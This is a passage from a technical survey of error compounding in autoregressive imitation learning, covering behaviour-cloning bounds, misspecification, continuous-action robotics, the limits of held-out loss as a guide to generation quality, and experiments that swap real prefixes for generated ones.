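The number of disagreements can still differ greatly depending on whether the learner or the expert drives. In the earlier example of the forking road, the learner turns the wrong way one time in ten and then gets all 100 steps wrong. When the expert drives, the learner's wrong choice at the fork is its only mistake. But in both cases, the chance of at least one disagreement is 10%. A run without any disagreement earns the expert's score, and a run with at least one loses at most $R$, so $\Delta$ is at most $R$ times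 that chance. Here the bound is $100 \times 0.1 = 10$ mistakes, which equals the learner's average.

The last step bounds this chance by the squared Hellinger distance. A deterministic expert always writes the same text after a given prompt. If the model gives that text probability $q$, the chance of a disagreement is $1 - q$. The squared Hellinger distance is $2 - 2\sqrt{q}$, which is always at least $1 - q$. At $q = 0.9$, the chance of a disagreement is 0.100 and the squared distance is 0.103.

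This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which is exact for a learner with a given error rate per step. The older analysis first used the training data to limit that rate to about $\log|\Pi|/n$ and then multiplied by $RT$. Each part of the analysis is exact for some problem, but the fork shows why the worst problem for one part need not be the worst for the other. A learner that matches all $n$ recordings has a chance of about $\log|\Pi|/n$ of turning the wrong way at the fork. This is its only mistake on the expert's road, so its error rate averaged over the steps is $T$ times smaller than that chance.

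### What the guarantee assumes

The class $\Pi$ has to contain the expert, and $\log|\Pi|$ has to stay roughly constant as $T$ grows. The second condition is reasonable for a transformer, which uses the same weights at every position. If each position had its own model, $\log|\Pi|$ would be proportional to $T$ and the older dependence on length would return.

The bound is also more informative about how the loss grows with sequence length than about how large the loss is. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 11 billion, so guaranteeing that the learner loses no more than a tenth of $R$ would take nearly 900 billion training sequences, far more than real networks learn from.

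Language also breaks the assumption of a deterministic expert, since two perfect copies of the same writer would soon choose different words. For such stochastic experts, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound:

$$\Delta \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{R\log n\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its score, and it is never more than $R$. The first term shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as much data. For text with a single overall score between 0 and 1, there is a simpler bound: the model's average score falls short of the expert's by at most the unsquared Hellinger distance. This bound is 0.058 in the example with a million models, compared with 0.014 for a deterministic expert, and it still doesn't depend on $T$.

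If every token can earn a point, $\sigma$ can be as large as $T$. Keeping the total loss fixed then takes a number of training sequences proportional to $T^2$, and Foster and colleagues prove that some problems do require this many. When the expert is deterministic, a number proportional to $T$ is enough. With a fixed amount of data, however, the bound on the total loss grows only in proportion to $T$, so the bound on the loss per token stays the same.

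These limits also apply to learners that can query the expert during training, as DAgger does. In one example with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every method loses at least a constant times $T/n$, even though the expert could recover from any mistake immediately. Interaction can still help if each position has its own model. It also helps in a two-step example where the expert's first action is very complicated but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step, because DAgger can learn the correction without learning the first action. Since that example has only two steps, the advantage doesn't come from sequence length.

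*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) adds a case in which length does matter. When the expert sometimes gives corrupted answers, even a learner that can query it may need a number of trajectories proportional to $T$. The paper argues that the best method for such feedback is on-policy distillation, in which the expert responds to the learner's own output.

### Experiments with horizons from 50 to 500

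Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to imitate expert networks in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari game where the player shoots down enemies. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average was at most 1 at every horizon. As the horizon grew, the learner's shortfall hardly changed in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. They suggest that longer recordings helped in BeamRider because they contain more examples of what to do.

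In their language task, a small six-layer transformer had to complete strings of three kinds of brackets, so that "([{" must end with "}])". Here, by contrast, with the number of training sequences fixed, the model failed more often as the required ending grew longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder, which requires a larger class of models. As evidence, they show that a measure of the size of the expert's weights also grew with length. In a simple driving task, both this measure and the failures grew only mildly.

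The explanation is plausible, but the size of the weights is only a rough measure of difficulty, and compounding errors would also have made long strings fail more often. The one experiment on language therefore doesn't establish that length is harmless. In all the experiments, the learner also had the same architecture as the expert, which favoured the theory by guaranteeing that the learner could represent the expert. There is no such guarantee when a model learns from human writing.

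### When no model in the class is right

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied the misspecified case. They ask how much worse the trained model is than the best one available:

$$D_H^2(P, \hat Q) \le C_{\mathrm{apx}} \cdot \min_{Q \in \Pi} D_H^2(P, Q) + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}^2(n)$$

The last term disappears with enough data, leaving the approximation ratio, $C_{\mathrm{apx}}$, as the remaining factor. A ratio of 1 would mean that training finds the best model in the class. With next-token log loss, the ratio can grow in proportion to $T$.

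*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose 99% of prompts call for 100 fair coin flips, written as zeros and ones, and the remaining 1% call for 100 ones in a row. The model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. It writes a one with probability $\sigma(\theta/10)$ after a common prompt and $\sigma(\theta)$ after a rare prompt, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$.

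| | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a one after a common prompt | 50% | 52.5% |
| Probability of a one after a rare prompt | 50% | 73.1% |
| Average log loss per sequence | 69.31 | 69.06 |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the truth | 0.020 | 0.081 |

With $\theta = 0$, the model is perfect on 99% of prompts and almost certain to fail on the rest. Raising $\theta$ to 1 adds 0.12 to the average log loss through the common prompts but lowers it by 0.38 through the rare ones, where the improvement accumulates over 100 tokens. Training therefore selects $\theta = 1$. The model is still practically useless on the rare prompts, since its chance of writing 100 ones in a row is about one in 40 trillion, and its coin flips on the common prompts are now biased.

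The chosen model is four times as far from the truth as the best one, measured by squared Hellinger distance. It is about 300 times as far in the version with 10,000 tokens, where the rare prompt comes up one time in 10,000 and the common flips depend on $\theta/100$.

Exposure bias does not cause this result. Each token depends only on the prompt, so it makes no difference whether the prefix is real or generated. The result also holds with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The cause is the objective, as Huszár argued. Someone who saw a model fall further behind the best available one as texts grew longer could easily mistake this effect of the loss for exposure bias.

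#### Can another training method avoid the growth?

Rohatgi and colleagues show that the data contain enough information to keep the approximation ratio from growing with sequence length. A method called the $\rho$-estimator compares every pair of models in the class by the probabilities they give to whole training sequences, with a cap on the influence of each sequence. It picks the model whose worst result against any other model is the least bad. This keeps the approximation ratio constant, but nobody could compare all possible settings of a neural network this way.

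Ordinary log loss has no finite ratio in the worst case, because the loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a single real token. If a token's true probability is never more than $W$ times the probability any of the models gives it, a version of log loss with a cross-validation step achieves a ratio of about $T\log W$. When distilling a teacher model whose probabilities are visible, an engineer can avoid the condition on $W$ by mixing a little of the teacher's probability into the student's inside the logarithm.

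They also prove that any method that trains on a sum of separate losses, one per position, can have an error larger than the best model's by a factor proportional to $T$, even if the learner knows the true distribution. But their proof gives each position its own model and uses an example where the best model's error is only $2^{-T}$. At 50 tokens that is about $10^{-15}$, so multiplying it by 50 would be harmless. The theorem rules out a better general guarantee but doesn't show that the effect is large in real models.

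Rohatgi and colleagues studied what efficient algorithms can achieve for linear models, in which a softmax turns a weighted sum of fixed features into next-token probabilities. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the ratio below every fixed power of $T$ when the model has at least $T$ features. Learning the sequence in chunks of $K$ tokens reduces the ratio to about $T/K$, at least when only two tokens are possible, but the computation grows steeply with $K$.

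Jiang and colleagues narrowed the gap in November 2026, also for models with a two-token vocabulary. Their efficient algorithm achieves a ratio of order $\sqrt{T}$, or the number of features if that is smaller. For sequences of 10,000 tokens, this reduces the ratio from order 10,000 to order 100. The algorithm gives less weight to the few sequences that would otherwise pull the model away from a good fit to the rest. They also prove that, if a widely held conjecture about computation is true, no efficient algorithm that must return a model from the class can do better than $\sqrt{T}$ in general.

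#### Does the growth depend on the measure?

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) argue in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that the factor of $T$ is an artifact of measuring error by Hellinger distance. If KL divergence is used for both the trained model and the best one, the approximation ratio is close to 1 at every length. The statistical term then grows with length, in proportion to $T\log|\Pi|/n$. They prove that no method can avoid this growth, but more data can offset it.

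In the coin example, the KL divergence from the truth is 0.69 for $\theta = 0$ and 0.44 for $\theta = 1$, so training picks the best model by this measure. But that model still produces biased flips after 99% of prompts. The result of Xu and colleagues is therefore reassuring only if KL divergence is the right measure of quality, which Huszár disputed.

Foster and colleagues also found that the effect of length depends on how misspecification is defined. If it means that even the best model in the class has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, the lost score can reach about $RT\varepsilon$. Under a stricter definition, which requires some model in the class to be close to the expert in $\chi^2$ divergence, the lost score doesn't grow with length.

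### When the outputs are continuous

A robot's motor commands are real numbers, and a learner will almost never reproduce one exactly. If the expert steers at 10 degrees and the learner at 10.01, they count as disagreeing, however little the difference matters. The probability of a disagreement is then 1, the squared Hellinger distance between the two deterministic policies is 2, and Foster and colleagues' bound is useless. Performance in this setting depends on whether small errors grow or fade.

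Suppose each step adds a new error of size $e$ and multiplies the existing error by a factor $a$. After 50 steps, the total is about $10e$ if $a = 0.9$, $50e$ if $a = 1$ and $1{,}160e$ if $a = 1.1$. This suggests that accumulated error may be a problem only in systems that amplify existing errors ($a > 1$).

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially with sequence length even in systems where disturbances die out whether the expert is in control or nobody acts. Their theorem covers every learner that returns a smooth policy, either deterministic or with the same random noise in every state. For each such learner, there is a problem on which its error in use is at least about $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the expert's recordings, up to a fixed ceiling, where $T$ is the number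 of steps. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings because the expert never strays in the one direction where they differ. The learner has to guess how strongly to respond to an error in that direction, a response written as $g$. In one version of the example, if the learner copies the expert wherever it has data, each step multiplies the error by $|1.5 + g|$ in the first system and $|g - 0.875|$ in the second. The first system's expert uses $g = -1.5$, which removes the error in one step, but the same response in the second system multiplies it by 2.375. The best compromise multiplies the error by about 1.19 in both systems, so it grows 31-fold in 20 steps.

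Doing nothing would keep either system stable, though it would not imitate the expert. In simulations of such a system, random actions produced smaller errors than any learned policy. With ordinary behaviour cloning, the error when the policy was run rose during training, even as the error on held-out recordings fell.

If the system amplifies disturbances when left alone, the error of any method that learns only from recordings of the expert can double at every step. Plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the recordings are varied enough, for instance because random disturbances push the expert slightly off course.

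#### Committing to several actions at once

Robots often use action chunking, which means carrying out several predicted actions before choosing again. In the simulations of Simchowitz and colleagues, chunking avoided the exponential growth. The benefit seems to come from predicting actions from past states, rather than from having fewer decisions in which to go wrong. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that policies do about as well if they choose a new action at every step from an older observation.

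The same paper shows that chunking can't always prevent exponential growth. With chunks of $k$ actions, the worst-case factor is still at least of order $(k+1)^{T/k}$. For $k = 10$ and $T = 100$ this is about $10^{10}$, compared with $10^{30}$ for single actions. Whether a real robot comes near the worst case depends on how strongly it amplifies errors. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) notes that theorists have assumed values for this amplification without measuring it, and that an arm moving freely may behave differently from one touching an object.

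Engineers can also round continuous actions to a fixed set of tokens, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses this case. Log loss then works as it does for text, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can itself grow exponentially.

#### A robot that predicts what it will see

Models that predict video have the same problem, because each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next. In *AR Forcing*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts what a robot's camera will see after a planned series of movements. They compared using real frames as training inputs with using the model's own predictions, keeping the recorded frame as the target. Unlike the next word in a text, this target stays correct whatever the model has predicted, because the robot's movements determine what the camera sees.

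On one outdoor dataset, the visual difference between predicted and real frames rose from 0.330 after one second to 0.533 after 16 seconds with ordinary training, and from 0.261 to 0.463 with training on the model's own predictions. The new method made the frames better throughout, but the increase over time was almost the same. On a second measure of visual difference, the increase was smaller with the new method, at 0.113 compared with 0.192. On another dataset, the new method's predictions at 16 seconds were worse than those of the ordinary model. Training was also 7.67 times slower.

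The drift in these figures is far from exponential. With ordinary training, the first measure rose by only 0.04 to 0.07 each time the prediction time doubled. Some of that rise would occur even if errors did not compound, because the distant future is harder to predict.

When a robot uses such a model to choose its actions, low prediction error may not be enough. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that error on held-out data was essentially unrelated to how often a planner reached its goal. The planner tries out actions that lead to states unlike the training data, and it tends to pick plans that the model scores too favorably.

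### Which results apply to text?

The exponential results don't carry over directly to language models. Tokens are discrete, so a model can reproduce the expert's choice exactly. The effect of each action on the state is also known, since each token is added to the end of the prefix. In the robot case, the learner fails because the system it controls is unknown.

For text, the dispute therefore depends mainly on misspecification. Those who say that training on real prefixes is harmless at any length assume that the model class contains the true distribution, or a model very close to it. No language model matches the distribution of human writing exactly, so this assumption is false if taken literally. Those who expect errors to grow faster than the text assume that some error remains however much data the model sees, and that the model recovers badly from it. That requires more than a small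 mismatch, and the coin example shows that errors can grow for reasons other than the prefixes.

The theory's bounds under misspecification can also become uninformative for long texts. Suppose the best available model's next-token probabilities are slightly wrong after every prefix, with a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 from the true probabilities at each step. Over 1,000 tokens, the squared distance between the model's distribution over whole texts and the true one is 1.99, out of a maximum of 2. Multiplying 1.99 by an approximation ratio gives a bound that every model satisfies, however bad its output. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that this measure of misspecification suits the training of large language models, and they leave finding a better one as an open problem.

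## Can held-out likelihood detect the problem?

Developers routinely measure a language model's loss on held-out text, but poor recovery from mistakes does not always raise that loss. They compute it on real prefixes, and a model can predict well from those while predicting badly from prefixes it generated itself. If the loss always reflected poor recovery, developers could settle much of the dispute with figures they already have.

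### Two models with the same loss

Suppose the true sequence is always 100 A's, and two models each write B with probability 0.01 after a prefix of only A's. Once a B has appeared, the "recovering" model still writes B with probability 0.01 at each step, while the "stuck" model writes only B's.

The test data contain no B's, so both models have the same held-out loss per sequence:

$$-100 \times \ln 0.99 = 1.005$$

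Both models have a perplexity of 1.01 per token and a 63.4% chance of making at least one mistake in a sequence. Yet the recovering model averages 1 wrong token per sequence and the stuck model about 37.2.

When there is only one right sequence, a model with loss $L$ writes it with probability $e^{-L}$, which is 0.366 here, and makes some mistake with probability 0.634. The loss doesn't depend on what the model does after the mistake. A bigger test set wouldn't help, because it would only contain more A's. Schmidt's four sentences illustrate the same gap, since test likelihood doesn't measure how the model divides the leftover probability among unseen sentences.

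The gap can be wider than in this pair. Suppose a model wrote B at the first position with probability 0.634. If it did, it would keep writing B's; otherwise it would make no mistakes. This model would also have a loss of 1.005, and it would average 63.4 wrong tokens. A model with the same loss that made at most one mistake per sequence, with overall probability 0.634, would average 0.634 wrong tokens, a hundredth as many. Plotting the loss by position would reveal the model that goes wrong at the start, but the plots for the recovering and stuck models would be identical.

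Real text is less clean than this because writers make mistakes. Suppose one test sequence in 1,000 contains a single stray B, followed by more A's. The stuck model gives that sequence a probability of zero, so its average loss becomes infinite, which reveals the problem.

Few networks are so extreme. The copying model from the earlier example repeats the previous letter 99 times in 100 and averages about 29 wrong tokens. Each stray B in the test data adds about 4.6 nats more to its loss than to the recovering model's, because the copying model gives the return to A a probability of only 0.01. Averaged over all the test sequences, that adds 0.0046 nats to a loss of about 1.01, an increase of less than half a percent that would be easy to overlook. Poor recovery does raise held-out loss, but only in proportion to how often real text contains the mistakes that the model fails to recover from.

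### Pinsker's inequality

A low enough loss would limit the damage whatever happened after a mistake. With many acceptable texts instead of one, the chance of leaving the data becomes the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$, between the real distribution $P$ and the model's distribution $Q$. Pinsker's inequality bounds it:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}$$

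If a judge scores whole texts between 0 and $R$, the average score of the model's texts differs from that of real texts by at most $R$ times this distance.

In the example, the real sequence involves no uncertainty, so the KL divergence equals the loss of 1.005. The bound on the distance is 0.71, fairly close to the true value of 0.634. But a sequence can have up to 100 errors, so a distance of 0.71 allows an average of up to 71 wrong tokens, and both models average well below that.

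Total variation never exceeds 1, and the right-hand side of the inequality reaches 1 when the divergence reaches 2 nats. Beyond that point, the inequality holds for any two distributions, even two with no sequence in common. At an error rate of 1%, the divergence reaches 2 nats after 199 tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the bound is informative only if the model's loss exceeds the entropy of the text by less than 0.002 nats per token. Another standard bound, $\sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, stays below 1 at every length, but at 10 nats it is already 0.99998. The Hellinger bounds in the previous section use the amount of training data rather than a measured loss, so they don't help an evaluator who has only the loss.

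Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, give an example close to the stuck model. Their model writes exactly as people do, except that at each word it has a $1/T$ chance of switching to random words for the rest of the text. With $T = 1{,}000$, this adds at most about 0.001 nats per word to the held-out loss, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to 20.02. But in the 1,000-word texts it generates, about 37% of the words are random on average.

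### Drift in generated text

Braverman and colleagues then looked for a similar effect in trained models. Perplexity on real text can be read as the number of plausible next words a model is choosing between. They calculated the corresponding number for generated text from the entropy of the model's predictions as it continued its own output. If a model matched the language it was trained on, the two numbers would agree.

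| Model | Training text | Real text | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a recurrent network | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM with convolutional layers | Billion Word corpus | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Billion Word corpus | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

All four models became less certain as they generated more text. The two trained on the Billion Word corpus come closest to the pair in the example. Their perplexities on real text differ by only 6%, so someone choosing between them by held-out loss would have seen almost no difference, but on generated text the LSTM's perplexity is 42% higher than the transformer's.

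A model can become more uncertain without making an error. If it wanders from a legal notice into a travel story, for example, it may simply face more possible next words. The measure can also miss bad output. Braverman and colleagues note that a model which picks words by their overall frequency shows no drift, although it writes gibberish. And when greedy decoding traps a model in a loop, the text becomes more predictable, so uncertainty falls instead of rising.

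They also found a correction. It raises the model's probability for each whole sequence to the power $1 + \alpha$, rescales the results to sum to one, and picks the $\alpha$ that gives the lowest held-out loss. At that minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to $\alpha$ is zero. The slope is proportional to the difference between the average log-probabilities of generated and real text, so the drift disappears. The loss can't get worse, because $\alpha = 0$ would leave the model unchanged. For long texts, Braverman and colleagues prove that it falls by at least roughly

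$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{drift in nats per word}}{\ln M}\right)^2$$

where $M$ is the size of the vocabulary.

GPT-2's drift from 23.7 to 61.2 is 0.95 nats, and its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The guaranteed improvement is therefore about 0.004 nats per token, which would lower the perplexity from 23.7 to 23.6. The real gain might be larger, but under the theorem even a drift this large could have almost no effect on the likelihood.

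Rescaling over all possible sequences is infeasible, so Braverman and colleagues also tested a version that needs less computation. It adjusts the probability of each word according to how uncertain the model would be about the word after it. On an LSTM, it lowered the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points. This result gives some support to Schmidt's view that generalisation is to blame. The drift was a sign that the model's likelihood could still be improved, and a correction fitted only to real text reduced the drift.

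Arora and colleagues compared perplexity with accumulated error more directly in GPT-2. Perplexity's correlation with per-step error (0.9997) is nearly guaranteed, because log-perplexity is the per-step error plus the entropy of the text. Its correlation with regret per token (0.4003) is weaker but more interesting, though it comes from a single model and so can't help a developer choose between two models.

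### Swings between training updates

Training produces a slightly different model after every update, so a developer also has to choose which version to keep. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* that held-out loss can be useless for this choice.

In their main task, a network again learned to control the walking figure in Walker2d by copying an expert. They made the learning problem as easy as they could. The network had 1,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each, the expert never acted at random, and the network could represent the expert's policy. The held-out loss fell smoothly throughout training, but the reward, which measures how well the figure walks over 1,000 steps, fluctuated widely, sometimes between one update and the next.

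To see why, Block and colleagues slightly changed the weights of a version that walked well, in two directions that training might have taken. They ran each altered network 20 times. The loss changed almost linearly with the weights, while the reward jumped erratically. A figure close to losing its balance may fall over after only a tiny change in its movements.

They traced the swings to the randomness of training on small batches of data. Supplying fresh recordings at every step didn't stop the swings, and neither did a different architecture or stronger regularisation. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate helped but slowed training down. The best remedy was to keep a running average of the weights:

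$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t + \gamma\,\theta_{t+1}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after update $t$, $\tilde\theta_t$ is their average, and $\gamma$ is a small number that sets how quickly old weights lose influence on the average. Averaging reduced the swings in every set-up and never made performance worse.

Something similar could happen in the two-letter language. No training sequence contains a B, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model does after a B. An update could therefore turn the recovering model into the stuck one while hardly changing the loss.

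Block and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on text, using transformers with 270 million parameters and a collection of simple children's stories. After each training update, the model continued the same story about a boy called Tim and his dog Spot, always taking the most probable token. The held-out loss barely moved during these updates, but the plot changed several times. For nine updates in a row, Tim and Spot fought over a ball until Tim's mother told them to share. After the next update, they shared it without being told. Two updates later, the ball fell into a pit and a friendly frog brought it out, and two updates after that, they were fighting again.

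This is weaker evidence than the results from the walking task. All the continuations are competent stories, and Block and colleagues measured how much they differed, not how good they were. Greedy decoding also exaggerates small changes. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny update can reverse their order, and everything after that point will be different. So the experiment shows that generated text is sensitive to changes that held-out loss doesn't reflect, but not whether its quality fluctuated. Even among control tasks, the swings were milder for a simulated humanoid and harmless for a simulated quadcopter.

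Averaging the weights, which made generation more stable, also produced the model with the lowest perplexity in the text experiments. The entropy correction likewise improved both stability and likelihood.

### Loss as a predictor of ability

Despite these examples, loss has been a useful guide to progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only harness what this training has produced. He proposes that developers across the industry compare their models by perplexity, which is computed from loss, and use it in setting safety standards.

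OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from its codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

These numbers look small because they are averages per token. Over a 100-token passage, an improvement of 0.156 nats per token makes the real text about six million times as probable. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how closely it tracks the performance people perceive.

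The same figures show that Pinsker's inequality guarantees little for real models. No model's expected loss can be lower than the entropy of the text, so if a newer model's loss is 0.156 nats per token lower, the older model's loss must be at least 0.156 nats above the entropy. At that rate, the older model's divergence from the text passes 2 nats by the thirteenth token, and beyond 2 nats the inequality places no limit on how much the two distributions can differ. Any link between low loss and good long outputs must therefore have another explanation.

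Models with similar loss have also differed greatly in ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart. It attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to training after pretraining and to the shift to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The post also warns that perplexities are hard to compare between developers because tokenisers and training data differ.

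In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), Ivanov quantified the part of model capability that loss does not capture. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. For each, he measured the tokeniser-adjusted log-perplexity of the base model (the version before later training). He then used that number and the release date to predict the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

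Perplexity and date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, so we can't tell from this how well perplexity alone would predict them. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models were improving. Measuring perplexity on code or on web pages made little difference.

Some of this extra improvement could come from better recovery, because developers often train reasoning models on text the models generated themselves. Ivanov's data can't separate that from other causes, such as better problem-solving methods or more time to think.

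A high loss doesn't prove that a model's output is bad either. As Ivanov notes, a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable.

The two-letter language helps explain how loss can predict ability in general and still fail to reveal poor recovery. Suppose both models improve, so that they write B after an all-A prefix only one time in 1,000. Their loss falls to 0.100. The recovering model, whose rate of writing B after an earlier B also falls, now averages 0.1 wrong tokens, and the stuck model averages 4.9. Within each kind of model, lower loss goes with better output. But the improved stuck model still makes nearly five times as many mistakes as the original recovering model, even though its loss is only a tenth as high.

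Held-out loss should therefore work best for comparing models with similar training, which probably recover from mistakes about equally well. The dispute over exposure bias requires comparing different training methods, such as teacher forcing and scheduled sampling, and some of these methods are designed to change how a model recovers. In such comparisons, the model with slightly lower held-out loss could easily be the one that generates worse text.

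### What else a test would have to measure

Besides held-out loss, an evaluator needs to know how likely a model is to make another mistake after the first one. Suppose a model in the two-letter language writes B with probability 0.01 after an A, and with some other probability $s$ after a B. Its held-out loss is 1.005 whatever the value of $s$, but the number of wrong tokens is not:

| Chance of another B right after a B ($s$) | Average wrong tokens in 100 |
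|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 8.4 |
| 99% | 28.7 |
| 100% | 37.2 |

Mistakes can become fifty times as likely after an error, as in the second row, and still only double the total. The damage becomes severe when the model takes many tokens to recover. At $s = 0.99$, a run of B's lasts 100 tokens on average if nothing cuts it short. An evaluator who looked only at the next few tokens after a mistake would have trouble telling 90% from 99%, though the totals differ by a factor of more than three, so the test has to follow the text long enough to see whether the error rate comes back down.

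The mistakes should also be the model's own. A random word inserted by an evaluator may have little effect on what the model writes next, whereas a false statement that was probable enough for the model to generate may affect everything that follows. The decoding rule also matters because it determines which mistakes the model makes.

Good recovery from errors wouldn't be enough to show that a model writes well. Huszár's hypothetical network, which tracks only its position and ignores the preceding words, recovers perfectly but writes badly. The evaluator therefore still needs the held-out loss, along with scores for complete texts at several lengths. If Block and colleagues' results on walking tasks carry over to text, those scores should come from several versions of the model saved during training, since a single version could be unusually good or bad.

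Identifying the first wrong token in a generated story, or telling whether the story has recovered 50 tokens later, is much harder than counting B's. It takes either human judges or an artificial language in which the evaluator knows the true probabilities.

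## Experiments that swap real prefixes for generated ones

If generated prefixes make a model's predictions worse, the model should predict better when an experimenter replaces its own text with human-written text. If errors also accumulate, the improvement should grow with the length of the replaced passage. Several groups tested these predictions between 2019 and 2022 on models tiny by current standards. The two most careful attempts reached opposite conclusions, largely because they measured different things.

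### Training text and new text

In 2019, Xu and colleagues gave small recurrent networks the opening words of news sentences, taken from either the training data or the test data, and had the networks finish them. They based the scores on how many short phrases in the completions also occurred in reference text. Scores fell as the openings got longer, and they fell further on test sentences. Networks trained with teacher forcing or scheduled sampling scored well after short openings but much worse after long ones from the test data. Adversarially trained networks scored lower after short openings, but their scores fell less as the openings got longer.

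Xu and colleagues used the difference in scores between training and test prefixes as a measure of exposure bias. But people wrote both kinds of prefix, so the experiment never compared real prefixes with generated ones. This is the basis for the objection, mentioned earlier, that it measured the ordinary generalisation gap. The scoring also favoured the training prefixes, because the reference text came from the same source as the prefixes. A network that had memorised a training sentence would have scored well by reproducing the rest of it.

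### Real, generated, shuffled and random prefixes

In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021), He, Zhang and colleagues made the comparison that the theory requires. This paper is the final version of the one from 2019 that earlier sections cited under a different title. They trained a 16-layer Transformer-XL (a transformer adapted to long texts) and a three-layer recurrent network on half of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words.

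Each model received the first 20 tokens of an article and a longer prefix of one of four kinds, then continued the text. The longer prefix was the real continuation, the model's own continuation, real text with the words shuffled, or words drawn at random from the vocabulary. He et al. saw no noticeable difference in quality between text that followed real prefixes and text that followed generated ones. The transformer wrote fairly good text even after shuffled words, and text with recognisable sentence structure after random ones.

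To put numbers on this, they defined two ratios. EB-M (the M stands for "marginal") compares the scores of 20-token continuations:

$$\text{EB-M}(l) = \frac{\text{score after real prefixes of length } l}{\text{score after generated prefixes of length } l}$$

The score could be BLEU, for example, computed against thousands of real passages. It measures whether the continuations look like Wikipedia text in general but not whether each one fits its prefix. EB-C ("conditional") addresses that by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with the true ones:

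$$\text{EB-C}(l) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim Q}\big[d\big(Q(\cdot \mid s),\, P(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[d\big(Q(\cdot \mid s),\, P(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]}$$

Here $s$ is a prefix of length $l$, and $d$ is either total variation distance or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence with a maximum of about 0.69. Both ratios equal 1 if the source of the prefix makes no difference and exceed 1 if generated prefixes are worse.

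EB-C requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows for Wikipedia, so He and colleagues used text from a 16-layer transformer in place of human writing. They sampled a training set from that model and trained a four-layer transformer on it. These are the two models with perplexities of 24 and 84 mentioned earlier.

For prefixes of 20 to 100 tokens, the transformer's EB-M stayed between 0.998 and 1.010 on every measure, and EB-C stayed between 1.000 and 1.027. The results for shuffled prefixes show that the measures could detect a bad prefix. These are the underlying scores at 60 tokens:

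| Prefix | BLEU (higher is better) | Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.376 | 0.109 |
| Generated | 0.375 | 0.111 |
| Shuffled | 0.342 | 0.207 |

By either measure, a generated prefix did only 2 or 3% as much damage as a shuffled one.

There was little sign that the effect accumulated with length. EB-C, measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, was 1.019 at 20 tokens and 1.009 at 100. The only measure that rose was EB-M with a version of BLEU that reflects variety, which went from 1.002 to 1.010. This might mean the model's text slowly becomes less varied, but the effect is very small at these lengths.

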